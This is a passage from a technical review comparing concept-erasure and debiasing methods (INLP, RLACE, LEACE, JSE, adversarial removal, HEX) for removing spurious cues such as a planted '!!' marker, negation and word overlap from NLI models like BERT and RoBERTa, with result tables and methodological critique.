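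5. They fitted each eraser and then a new linear classifier on the altered representations.

They repeated this five times, each time with a newly fine-tuned BERT. The table gives average accuracy on the test set, followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Method | 50% agreement | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no erasure) | 84.6 / 81.5 | 84.4 / 79.7 | 83.7 / 75.8 | 80.5 / 65.3 | 74.3 / 49.7 |
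| INLP | 84.6 / 81.5 | 84.5 / 79.7 | 83.9 / 76.5 | 66.6 / 57.6 | 55.0 / 48.1 |
| RLACE | 84.6 / 81.5 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 82.4 / 72.2 | 80.4 / 66.7 | 78.3 / 61.2 |
| LEACE | 84.5 / 81.4 | 84.0 / 78.3 | 83.5 / 75.4 | 81.7 / 70.8 | 79.8 / 67.6 |
| JSE | 84.6 / 81.4 | 84.4 / 79.7 | 83.8 / 76.5 | 82.3 / 70.9 | 79.9 / 63.4 |

With no correlation between cue and label, erasure barely reduced accuracy. It also brought almost no improvement at 60% and 70% agreement, and RLACE lowered worst-group accuracy by nearly four points at 70%. Erasure helped only when the correlation was strong enough for ordinary training to fail badly. Without erasure, raising the agreement from 50% to 90% lowered worst-group accuracy by 32 points. LEACE recovered a little over half of that loss, and JSE a little over 40%. LEACE's four-point lead over JSE is only tentative evidence that it works better, since it comes from five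 runs with standard errors of more than a point each.

Up to 70% agreement, accuracy with INLP was within 1.5 points of accuracy without erasure in every group. At 80%, accuracy with INLP fell sharply. Its standard error was 4.5 points, so single runs typically differed from the average by about 10 points. INLP probably destroyed most of the task information in some runs and not in others. At 90%, the classifier was only slightly better than guessing after INLP.

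RLACE and LEACE each removed a single direction, and in theory the best direction is the same for both. But at 60% agreement, RLACE changed each group's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while LEACE had already made the majority groups less accurate than the minority groups. RLACE's search stopped once a probe's accuracy fell below 51%, and it had apparently settled on a different direction. The new classifiers also had a heavy penalty on large weights, so two erasers could have given different results even if they deleted the same direction. For the same reason, the SPLINCE eraser of Holstege and colleagues might not have matched LEACE here.

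The table omits adversarial removal because it never worked on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network against the probe, aiming to lower the probe's accuracy below 55% while keeping the network accurate on the main task. They failed despite extensive tuning, which included reducing the adversarial loss weight from 1 to 0.01.

### Opposite errors behind equal averages

At 90% agreement, LEACE and JSE have nearly the same average accuracy, but they get different pairs wrong.

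| Group | ERM | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, "!!" (majority) | 96.1% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 68.1% | 88.2% |
| Not contradiction, no "!!" (majority) | 97.1% | 56.5% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 93.9% |
| Contradiction, no "!!" (minority) | 52.1% | 50.6% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 63.4% |
| Not contradiction, "!!" (minority) | 51.8% | 58.3% | 93.7% | 91.8% | 74.0% |

(The worst-group figures in the first table can be lower than any figure here, because they average the lowest group of each run, which is not always the same group.)

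Without erasure, accuracy was about 45 points higher in the majority groups than in the minority groups. JSE reduced this gap to 22 points, so its classifier still treated "!!" as evidence of contradiction. With LEACE, accuracy was 22 points higher in the minority groups, so its classifier treated "!!" as evidence against contradiction. Theory predicts this reversal when an eraser hides a cue that is correlated with the label.

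Which error is worse depends on where one uses the model. LEACE has the better worst-group accuracy, but if new data had the same 90% agreement as the training data, the group accuracies imply an overall accuracy of about 71% with LEACE, compared with 89% with JSE and 92% without erasure.

Holstege and colleagues reported that INLP, RLACE and LEACE do much worse on the most common groups, with a similar pattern in all their datasets. On MultiNLI, this is true of RLACE and LEACE at high agreement, but not clearly of INLP, whose accuracy was close to chance in every group. They found more direct evidence of the reversal in photographs of birds. Using Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction, they found that, after INLP, the classifier labelled one waterbird a landbird because of the water behind it.

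### Better results on images

The bird photographs come from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, so the background is also a planted cue. A second image experiment used CelebA. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and the cue was the person's sex. The table shows worst-group accuracy at 90% agreement, again on a test set where the cue and the label are uncorrelated.

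| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (no erasure) | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial removal | 70.2% | 57.0% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% |

JSE did far better than the other methods on both. On Waterbirds, it matched a model trained on data without the correlation, while RLACE and LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points, although both raised it on MultiNLI. Adversarial removal reached its target on the image data, with a probe accuracy below 55%, but the classifier trained afterwards relied on the cue about as much as before, so a probe's failure during training is weak evidence that the cue is gone.

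Holstege and colleagues suspected that JSE lost its advantage on text because fine-tuning makes the cue and task directions overlap in BERT's [CLS] vector, which would violate JSE's assumption that they are orthogonal. The JSE results above fit this explanation, since JSE removed only part of the cue and lowered accuracy somewhat in the majority groups. But the researchers did not measure the overlap directly.

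### Erasing a cue the classifier does not use

A second experiment on MultiNLI tested whether erasers preserve task performance. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a clean BERT on pairs without "!!", then fitted the erasers on data in which the marker agreed with the label to varying degrees. Because the clean model does not use the marker, a perfect eraser should leave its accuracy unchanged.

Every eraser except JSE lowered accuracy, and the drop grew as the agreement in the fitting data increased. The classifier had no helpful shortcut to remove, so the drop must have come from damage to the information the model uses for inference.

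The result also supports the suspicion about fine-tuning, since JSE could leave the task intact when BERT had never seen the marker during fine-tuning, but not when BERT had learned the marker and the task together. The evidence is indirect, however, because an eraser that changed nothing would also leave accuracy unchanged. Holstege and colleagues concluded that JSE had removed the features related to the marker without removing task features, but unchanged accuracy supports only the claim that the task features remained. JSE may have removed little of the marker, because it removes a direction only if that direction predicts the cue better than the label, and a BERT fine-tuned without "!!" may represent the marker only weakly.

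Kumar and colleagues had already tested INLP in 2022 on clean classifiers, meaning ones that did not use the concept being removed. Their four datasets covered natural language inference, sentiment analysis, the detection of mentions in tweets, and a synthetic text task. INLP made the classifiers either use the concept or become less accurate on the main task, whatever the correlation between the concept and the task. It generally removed more task information as the correlation increased, until the classifier was only guessing.

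Their theorem implies that changing the number of rounds does not solve the problem. Stopping early may leave a classifier more sensitive to the cue than the original, and further rounds remove more of the information needed for the task.

The finding that INLP does harm regardless of the correlation seems to conflict with the "!!" experiment, where INLP was harmless at 50% agreement. The two experiments differ in several ways, possibly including the stopping rule. Holstege and colleagues stopped INLP as soon as a statistical test no longer showed that the probe was better than a constant guess. If the marker was hard to detect, INLP could have stopped before it did any damage.

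### Toy data with known features

Nobody knows which of BERT's features truly encode contradiction, so accuracy has to serve as an indirect measure of what an eraser removed. Holstege and colleagues therefore also compared the erasers on their artificial data, which has 20 numbers per example. One number was the cue feature and another the task feature, with a correlation of ρ between them. The other 18 were noise. Each label depended on its own feature through

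P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3z)),

where z is the feature's value. The labels are thus noisy, and even a classifier that used only the task feature would be right on only about 84% of examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data without the correlation, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no erasure) | 81.9% | 81.6% | 80.7% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
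| INLP | 81.7% | 77.3% | 61.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| RLACE | 81.2% | 77.7% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 52.3% |
| LEACE | 81.8% | 76.3% | 68.6% | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| JSE | 82.0% | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

INLP, RLACE and LEACE reduced performance on the worst group at every correlation above zero. The classifier relied little on the cue before erasure, because the task feature was just as easy to read as the cue feature. Erasure therefore had little to correct and could do a lot of damage. In the "!!" experiment, the marker was presumably much easier to detect than a contradiction, so the classifier relied on it more after ordinary training and erasure could help more.

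Holstege and colleagues tested which features survived by using linear regression to reconstruct both from the altered representations. They used data in which the features were uncorrelated, so the regression could not predict one from the other. JSE preserved the task feature, while the other erasers removed at least part of it. JSE, INLP and RLACE removed the cue feature to a similar extent. After LEACE, a classifier could no longer predict the cue label, but the regression could still recover part of the cue feature.

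The LEACE result is less strange than it seems. As in the earlier two-feature example, LEACE leaves only one score that combines the two features, here

s = z_task − ρ z_cue.

This score is uncorrelated with the cue only in data with the original correlation. If ρ was 0.8 in the fitting data and is zero in the test data, s explains about 39% of the variance of the cue feature and 61% of the variance of the task feature. An eraser's guarantee therefore may not hold on test data with a different correlation, even if the features are the same. By this reasoning, RLACE should leave a similar score, and its group accuracies were close to LEACE's. It is unclear why the regressions showed a difference between the two methods.

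Holstege and colleagues also varied the conditions to see how much JSE's success depended on them:

- With an angle of 75 degrees instead of 90 between the cue and task directions, JSE removed a little of the task and left a little of the cue. It still outperformed the other erasers, which now removed task information even when the features were uncorrelated.
- With few examples and a high correlation, JSE had difficulty separating the two features. INLP became worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the task feature also predicts the cue, and INLP then removes it.
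- With a cue that was much easier to predict than the label, JSE lost accuracy at ρ = 0.9. Adjusting the test that assigns directions to the cue or the task corrected this.

The last case may also be relevant to "!!". If the marker was much easier to predict than contradiction, this could have contributed to JSE's weaker results on MultiNLI, along with any overlap that fine-tuning caused.

### Why success with "!!" does not carry over to natural cues

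"!!" is an easy case for erasure because it is irrelevant to the judgement. If erasure fails on "!!", that suggests it may also fail on natural cues that are just as strongly correlated with the label, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work on them.

"!!" is also easier to isolate in the input. It consists of the same characters in the same place every time, and its effect on the meaning, unlike that of "never", does not depend on the rest of the sentence. Overlap is even harder to isolate, because a network compares the two sentences both to detect overlap and to judge whether one follows from the other. The directions for overlap and entailment may therefore be much closer together than those for "!!" and contradiction.

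The planted and natural correlations also differ in strength. In MultiNLI, contradictions are about 30 percentage points more common among pairs with negation than among those without, which corresponds to about 65% agreement in the planted design. No eraser raised worst-group accuracy by more than 0.7 points at 60% or 70% agreement. The large improvements came at 80% and 90%, where the cue was far more informative than negation is in MultiNLI.

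In practice, no one would need an eraser for "!!", because a program can delete the marker from the text before the model reads it. That doesn't work for a word like "never", because deleting it changes what the hypothesis claims.

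## Experiments on the cues MultiNLI already contains

Negation and word overlap are harder to add or delete than "!!", but experimenters can control how often these cues agree with the label by choosing which pairs to keep. They can also use a clean classifier for comparison. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues used both methods to test whether the failures their theorems predict occur with negation.

### Measuring reliance on negation

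Kumar and colleagues reduced the task to contradiction or not, and counted a hypothesis as containing the cue if it had a word such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They drew 10,000 pairs from the MultiNLI training set, kept a fifth of them for testing, and changed the sizes of the groups to create datasets with different levels of agreement,

κ = (pairs in the majority groups) / (all pairs).

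The cue and the label are uncorrelated when κ is 0.5 and always agree when κ is 1. Most of the experiments used RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on the task, followed by a linear classifier.

They measured a classifier's reliance on the cue with a spuriousness score,

ψ = |1 − A / A*|,

where A is its accuracy on the minority groups and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same pairs. A score of zero means that the two classifiers do equally well. In the invented table of 1,000 pairs near the start, the classifier that relies on negation is right on 35% of minority pairs. If the other classifier, with 87%, serves as the clean one, the score is 1 − 35/87, or 0.60.

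Kumar and colleagues used an artificial task where they could edit the cue in the text and measure more directly how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. The score agreed well with this change, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.95 depending on how much noise they added to the labels.

The score can still mislead. A classifier that guessed at random would get half of the minority pairs right and score 0.43 in the example without using negation at all. A classifier that treated negation as evidence against contradiction might get 97% of the minority pairs right and score only 0.11. Erasers can produce both kinds of classifier, so the score means little without the accuracy on the majority groups. The clean classifier is also an imperfect standard for negation. Its fine-tuning data contained none of the negation words, so it may handle them badly, which would lower A* and make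 other classifiers look less dependent on the cue.

### INLP on a classifier that does not use negation

The main experiment tested whether INLP leaves a clean classifier alone:

1. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and its classifier on pairs without negation words, then froze both.
2. They trained a linear probe to detect negation in a dataset with a given κ, and projected out the direction it used.
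3. They repeated this for about 20 rounds and measured the frozen classifier's accuracy after each one.

Although the classifier did not use negation, INLP reduced it to random guessing at every level of agreement tested except 0.5. BERT showed the same pattern as RoBERTa. The exception at 0.5 makes these results easier to reconcile with the "!!" experiment, in which INLP did no harm when cue and label were uncorrelated.

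INLP went wrong by removing directions for the task. At a κ of 0.5, the first probe detected negation no better than chance, so the clean network's representation seemed to contain no linear trace of it. The probe's accuracy rose with κ, which could only have happened because it was predicting the label, which correlated with negation. INLP then removed the directions the probe had used to predict the label.

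It is less certain that the representation contained no trace of negation. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001. A probe trained for longer might have found a weak signal, and INLP might then have removed different directions.

The test is also somewhat artificial, since there is no reason to erase a cue the classifier does not use. But a real user would face the same problem once INLP had removed the cue itself, as in the two-feature example.

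### Adversarial removal of negation

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network, the classifier and the probe together. This method reverses the sign of the probe's gradient before passing it to the network, so that the network's updates make negation harder for the probe to detect. They varied the weight on the probe's loss from 0.00001 to 2 and compared the results with those of ordinary training, using 20 passes through the data for both.

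On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower spuriousness score than ordinary training at every level of agreement, but the score remained well above zero. None of the adversarial strengths tested brought it to zero, and BERT gave similar results. On the two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score.

The probe's accuracy was not enough to determine whether negation was gone. It levelled off well above 50%, at a value that depended on κ. Some of the accuracy above 50% is unavoidable, because anything that predicts the label also predicts a cue correlated with it, as z₁ did in the two-feature example. The probe may therefore have been detecting negation, contradiction or a mixture of the two.

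Kumar and colleagues started with a clean classifier, trained on data with a κ of 0.5, but applying adversarial removal on correlated data raised its spuriousness score. They attributed the increase to the method, but the task loss may have caused it, because ordinary training on correlated data also teaches a network to use the cue. They could have distinguished the two explanations by continuing to train the same clean classifier without the adversary.

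### Removing a marker, negation and overlap from the same model

The clean classifier had learned not to rely on negation words, so these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the task needs the cue. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, addressed this by using INLP to remove three cues from RoBERTa-large: a "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, negation, and word overlap.

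They expected removing a needed feature to do more damage because a network combines such features with others. For example, it has to combine the negation with the adjective to represent "not good", and a probe can detect "not" from that combination. Removing every trace of the negation would therefore remove the combination too.

They first estimated how often each cue is needed. A language model replaced the cue with other words that fit the sentence, and the researchers checked whether the correct label changed. They then ran the erasure experiment:

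1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a subset of MultiNLI in which cue and label were independent.
2. They applied INLP to its representation of 1,024 numbers.
3. As the rounds progressed, they trained new linear classifiers for the cue and the task, again on balanced data.
4. They reported task accuracy mainly for the minority group, such as non-entailments with high overlap.

| Cue | Edits that changed the correct label | Linear probe accuracy without erasure | Task accuracy as INLP proceeded |
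|---|---|---|---|
| "!!" | 0% | 100% | No large change |
| Negation | 80% | 86.7% | Much higher than for overlap, then a sudden drop |
| Overlap | 70% | 90.5% | A large drop at around 300 rounds, when the probe also began to fail |

The probe accuracies come from a separate RoBERTa-large model with ordinary training. Joshi and colleagues published the erasure results as curves, without exact accuracies. Erasing overlap lowered average accuracy over all development pairs, but by less than it lowered accuracy on the minority group.

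The results support a difference between "!!" and the natural cues, but how often a cue was needed does not by itself explain how much damage erasing it did. Removing overlap did more harm than removing negation, even though the researchers estimated that negation was needed at least as often. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 examples.

A correlation between cue and label cannot explain the damage either, because Joshi and colleagues had balanced the data. The two remaining explanations are that overlap shares directions with the features the model needs for inference, as they argued, or that INLP destroyed unrelated information by removing around 300 directions, close to a third of the total.

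Two further tests could distinguish these explanations, but Joshi and colleagues reported neither. The first is to remove 300 random directions, which would show how much of the damage comes just from removing that many. *LEACE* included this control when erasing part of speech. The second is to erase overlap with mean projection, which removes only one direction. If accuracy still fell, the explanation based on shared features would be much stronger.

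### Debiased word embeddings

Two years earlier, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tried to suppress lexical cues without labelling them. They did not use BERT for these experiments. Their model read each sentence with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in order in both directions, and produced one vector per sentence, h₁ for the premise and h₂ for the hypothesis. It then combined these into

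m = [h₁; h₂; h₁ − h₂; h₁ ⊙ h₂],

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number, and passed m to a small neural network that predicted the label.

Their list of contradiction words was "not", "no", "any", "never" and "anything". It thus overlaps only partly with the one that Kumar and colleagues used. For each cue, they built two kinds of test set:

- The balanced sets contain 1,100 MultiNLI pairs each. In one, every hypothesis has a contradiction word and half of the pairs are contradictions. The other has the highest word overlap they could find, and half of the pairs are entailments.
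- The stress tests add a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis without changing the label. "And false is not true" adds a contradiction word. "And true is true" lowers the overlap, so a model that relies on overlap should miss more entailments.

Zhou and Bansal's first method worked on word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words at the network's input. They trained a small additional network to predict the NLI label from these vectors, and used gradient reversal to train the vectors to make it fail. The idea came from researchers who had tried to make the vectors for words like "doctor" gender-neutral. Zhou and Bansal tested three versions, which gave the additional network a single word's vector, a word's vector with the vector of the other sentence, or one sentence vector.

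The table shows accuracy on the pairs for which the cue suggests the wrong label, and its last row shows accuracy on the ordinary development set.

| Test set | Baseline | Word | Word and other sentence | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words, balanced | 45.3% | 49.5% | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| Contradiction words, stress test | 37.0% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| Overlap, balanced | 58.5% | 56.2% | 54.5% | 55.5% |
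| Overlap, stress test | 40.2% | 35.6% | 39.6% | 29.1% |
| MultiNLI development set | 70.0% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 67.2% |

The best version gained about four points on contradiction words. Every version did worse on overlap and lost at least two points on ordinary pairs. Zhou and Bansal attributed the difference to where each cue arises. A model can associate "never" with contradiction from that word's vector alone. The overlap cue arises when a later part of the network compares the two sentences, which it can do no matter how neutral the individual word vectors are.

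### HEX: a projection against a bag-of-words model

Their second method left the word embeddings alone and changed how the upper part of the model used them. They added a bag-of-words model, which receives the words of both sentences without their order. Such a model can learn that "never" suggests contradiction and that shared words suggest entailment, but it cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". A projection called HEX, which other researchers had developed for images, then pushed the main model to learn something else:

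1. The main model and the bag-of-words model each produce a representation of the pair.
2. A shared final network computes one output from both representations (F_A), one from the main representation alone (F_P) and one from the bag-of-words representation alone (F_G). It replaces whichever representation is missing with zeros.
3. During training, HEX removes from F_A the part that lies along F_G:

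   F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A.

4. Training minimises a weighted sum of the prediction losses for F_L and F_G.
5. At test time, the model uses F_P and applies no projection.

The formula in step 3 gives the residuals of a linear regression. If each row represents one sentence pair in a training batch, these residuals are the part of the joint output that no linear function of the bag-of-words output can predict across that batch.

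The next table gives averages over five runs. In each balanced set, the cue is right on half the pairs and wrong on the other half, so the figures for pairs on which it is right can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Balanced test set | Model | Cue wrong | Cue right | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words | Baseline | 45.7% | 95.3% | 70.5% |
| Contradiction words | HEX | 56.3% | 88.9% | 72.6% |
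| Overlap | Baseline | 59.4% | 93.2% | 76.3% |
| Overlap | HEX | 69.3% | 80.9% | 75.1% |

HEX improved accuracy by about ten points on pairs where either cue pointed to the wrong label, and accuracy on the ordinary development set fell only from 69.8% to 68.4%. But for the overlap cue, HEX lost more accuracy on entailments than it gained on non-entailments. A model that had merely become less likely to answer "entailment" would show the same pattern. The result for contradiction words is better, since accuracy over all pairs rose, but part of it could be explained by the model answering "contradiction" less often in general.

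On the stress tests, HEX raised accuracy on the difficult pairs from 38.7% to 48.0% for contradiction words and from 37.6% to 46.6% for overlap. The gain for overlap is uncertain because the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.6 points across runs.

Unlike the erasers discussed earlier, HEX needs no cue labels and acts on everything the bag-of-words model learns. It therefore covers cues nobody has thought of, but it also discourages the model from using legitimate evidence, such as the relation between "dog" and "animal". HEX only affects training, so it does not guarantee that the final representation hides either cue. Zhou and Bansal analysed one pair and found that "no" still pushed the model strongly towards contradiction after HEX, although other words had gained influence.

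The improvements may not carry over to stronger models. Zhou and Bansal's ordinary BERT already correctly classified 87.0% of the non-entailments in the balanced overlap set, well above the BiLSTM with HEX. But it found only 6.5% of the entailments in the overlap stress test, so it still depended on overlap. They did not apply HEX to BERT. BERT compares the sentences throughout the network and, they argued, lacks a single vector rich enough to regularise in this way.

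### Overlap erasure has not been tested on HANS

No published study appears to have erased natural overlap with INLP, RLACE, LEACE, SPLINCE or TC-LEACE and then scored the model on HANS. Joshi and colleagues came closest with their INLP experiment, but they scored the model on pairs from MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues' tests of SPLINCE and He and colleagues' tests of TC-LEACE did not involve NLI.

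The choice of test set matters a great deal. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Ordinary BERT correctly classified 82.5% of the non-entailments in these MultiNLI pairs and 12.9% of those in HANS. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% and 56.2%. This leaves erasure little to correct on the MultiNLI pairs. HANS leaves more, but many of its sentences use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives. A model may fail on these sentences because it never learned the construction, and removing overlap would not teach it.

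Overlap is also harder to erase than negation because it is a relation between two sentences. Suppose two numbers represent each sentence pair. The first is 1 if the premise mentions a doctor and −1 if it does not, and the second is the same for the hypothesis. The sentences match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four cases are equally common, the matching and differing pairs have the same mean, (0, 0). No linear classifier trained with a convex loss can then beat a constant guess about whether the sentences match, so mean projection and LEACE would change nothing. But a later layer that multiplies the two numbers, as Zhou and Bansal's model does, makes the match easy to detect, because the product is 1 for every matching pair and −1 for every other pair.

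An overlap eraser therefore has to be applied after the network has compared the sentences. The probe accuracy of 90.5% in RoBERTa-large suggests that much, though not necessarily all, of the information about overlap is linear by the last layer. Results from other tasks are somewhat encouraging. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that after LEACE removed grammatical relations between words from translation and semantic parsing models, linear probes recovered them with at most 9.7% accuracy. The effect on the models' performance suggested that most of the grammatical information they used was linear, though the same may not be true of overlap.

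Word overlap is a matter of degree, and Rajaee and colleagues found that the bias reverses between complete and low overlap. An eraser fitted to a single threshold may therefore miss part of the range where the model fails. A useful test would fit the eraser and then refit the classifier on MultiNLI, and report HANS results separately for entailments and non-entailments. If the results were combined, a model that simply answered "entailment" less often could appear to have improved.

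### Frozen and refitted classifiers

The drop to random guessing in Kumar and colleagues' experiments depends on the classifier being frozen. Once INLP has removed the one direction that this classifier uses, the classifier gives every pair the same answer, even if other directions still contain the information required to tell the pairs apart. In these experiments, the representation shrank during INLP but did not vanish.

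In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues therefore refitted the classifier after every projection. This reduced the damage, but accuracy on MultiNLI still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. Natural negation corresponds to a κ of about 0.65 in a balanced design, so this result does not show how much accuracy a refitted classifier would lose on unmodified MultiNLI. They also refitted for only one pass through the data, so more training might have recovered more accuracy.

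Refitting also reduced the harm from stopping INLP early, at least in their artificial task, where the classifier had to detect number words and the cue was sentence length. When they stopped at the first drop in accuracy, with κ at 0.8, changing the sentence length moved the frozen classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points and the refitted one's by about 10. Both depended on the cue more than the original classifier had.

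Joshi and colleagues refitted the classifier on balanced data, so the losses they observed are harder to attribute to it. Removing overlap with INLP made the task harder for any new linear classifier they trained, and removing negation eventually did too. But these results, like the refitted results of Kumar and colleagues, concern only INLP. Since mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE are equivalent after refitting without a penalty, one experiment with any of them would show whether removing one direction for negation or overlap causes similar losses.

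## Interventions and probes on trained inference models

Researchers use erasure to test models as well as to repair them. They erase a concept from a trained model and see whether its answers change. For NLI, this could show whether a particular model relies on negation or overlap, and so whether it needs repair. But the test has the same main weakness as the repair, because an eraser fitted to data in which cue and label are correlated removes more than the cue.

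### Amnesic probing

An ordinary probe can show that a representation encodes a property, but not whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed testing for use by removing the property with INLP, passing the altered representation to the rest of the model and measuring how much the predictions change. When they tested BERT's predictions of missing words, they found that a probe's accuracy on properties such as part of speech was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on them.

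Removing many directions can disrupt a model no matter what the directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore used two controls:

1. They removed the same number of random directions. Only a larger effect from the INLP directions counts as evidence that the model used the property.
2. They gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained the layers after the eraser. If this restores performance, the eraser presumably removed little else.

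Kumar and colleagues' clean classifier shows that removing a concept can change a model's answers even if the model did not use that concept. The classifier had not learned to use negation, but removing negation with INLP reduced its accuracy to chance. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that it relied on negation.

The first control would not have prevented this mistake. Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional representation leaves, on average, 1 − k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, including the classifier's weights. Kumar and colleagues ran about 20 rounds of INLP on a 768-dimensional representation. Removing 20 random directions would have left 97%, so the classifier would have worked almost as before, and the contrast with INLP would have looked like strong evidence of reliance. The control accounts for how many directions the eraser removes,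 but not for whether they encode the cue or the task. It is more useful when an eraser removes much of the representation. In Joshi and colleagues' overlap experiment, removing 300 random directions out of 1,024 would have left only about 71%.

The second control can also make a classifier appear to depend on a cue it never used. In the two-feature example with equal noise, a classifier that uses only z₁ is right on 97.7% of pairs. Complete erasure lowers this to 80.2%. Adding the correct cue value and refitting raises it to 96.7%, because the refitted classifier can use that value to undo most of the subtraction in s = z₁ − 0.6 z₂. This recovery suggests that the eraser removed little besides the cue, and hence that the original classifier depended on the cue.

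A better control would be a second linear classifier, fit to the same frozen representations but only on pairs in which cue and label are uncorrelated. If applying the same eraser affected both classifiers equally, the effect would not be evidence that the first classifier relied on the cue.

### Measuring the effect on one label against another

A model may use a cue to choose between two labels but not between two others. Jacovi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They compared the label the model predicts, which they called the fact, with one alternative, the foil. If p stands for the model's probabilities before an intervention and q for those after it, the effect is

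δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil).

Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.6, neutral 0.2 and contradiction 0.2, and erasing overlap changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Entailment's share of the combined probability of entailment and neutral falls from 0.75 to 0.375, an effect of 0.375. Its share of the combined probability of entailment and contradiction falls from 0.75 to 0.6, an effect of 0.15.

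With a linear final layer, each fraction is a logistic function of u · z, where z is the representation and u is the difference between the two labels' weights. An intervention therefore changes the fraction for a pair of labels only if it moves the representation along u. Jacovi and colleagues also projected the representation onto u to isolate what distinguishes the two labels. The projection leaves u · z, and hence δ, unchanged.

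The researchers first checked the method with planted cues. In one version of MultiNLI, every entailment hypothesis began with "Indeed," and all other hypotheses began with "Though,". Models trained on such data were over 97% accurate, so they had evidently learned the markers. The researchers then masked each word of the hypothesis in turn and ranked the words by their effect. In 96% to 98% of cases, the method correctly identified the marker, or ranked another word first when the marker was irrelevant to the two labels. This supports the measure, but the check used masking, so it doesn't show that erasing a concept isolates it equally well.

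For the natural cues, they used two different interventions:

| Cue | Intervention | Labels compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content-word overlap | Erased with INLP at the last layer | Entailment against neutral | 0.433 |
| Full content-word overlap | Erased with INLP at the last layer | Entailment against contradiction | 0.006 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Added by rewriting the sentence | Contradiction against entailment | 0.195 |
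| Negation in the hypothesis | Added by rewriting the sentence | Contradiction against neutral | 0.051 |

The result for overlap matches the label counts, in which full overlap was mainly evidence that a pair is not neutral. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that the model uses overlap to separate entailment from neutral. But Kumar and colleagues' objection applies here, because few pairs with full overlap are neutral, so a probe for overlap can also use whatever distinguishes neutral pairs from the others. Removing those features would make entailment and neutral harder to separate even for a classifier that ignored overlap. The effect of 0.433 shows that the eraser removed something the classifier used, but not that it was overlap. RoBERTa-large's accuracy of 56.2% on the non-entailments in HANS is better evidence of reliance on overlap, although unfamiliar constructions may explain part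 of it.

### Adding negation instead of erasing it

Jacovi and colleagues also tried to erase negation, but the results were inconclusive. They suspected that the last layer no longer encoded negation detectably, even though the model used it. But Joshi and colleagues' linear probe detected negation with 86.7% accuracy in another RoBERTa-large model. The two studies used different models and data, either of which may explain the disagreement.

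They therefore took 180 pairs without negation, of which the model had labelled 90 entailment and 90 neutral, and rewrote each hypothesis to include a negation while trying to preserve its meaning. For example, they changed "A man is moving on the water" to "A man is not sitting still on the water". A model that relied only on meaning should usually give both versions the same label.

Negation had almost four times as much effect on the choice between contradiction and entailment as on the choice between contradiction and neutral. The label counts would not lead one to expect this. In MultiNLI, 21.4% of pairs with negation in the hypothesis are entailments and 17.6% are neutral, so negation should be at least as useful for ruling out neutral. The model may have learned something other than the plain correlation, but there are two less interesting explanations:

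- The logistic function is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The same shift along u changes a fraction of 0.5 much more than one of 0.99, so the effect depends on how confident the model was to begin with.
- Some rewrites changed the meaning. "The street is not empty" claims less than "The street is crowded", the sentence it replaced.

Rewriting a sentence and erasing a cue test different parts of the model. A rewritten sentence passes through the whole network, so it can reveal a cue that early layers turn into evidence of contradiction. Erasure at the last layer tests only what the final classifier uses. As Jacovi and colleagues pointed out, an earlier layer may have used the cue even if erasing it at the last layer has no effect.

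### Present in the representation but not used

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested whether models trained to avoid relying on shortcuts contain less information about them. They trained models with methods that discourage biased predictions, then probed the representations for known biases on several datasets, including NLI datasets. Their information-theoretic measure accounted for both how accurate a probe became and how easily it learned to extract a bias. The more strongly training pushed the models away from biased predictions, the easier the biases were to extract.

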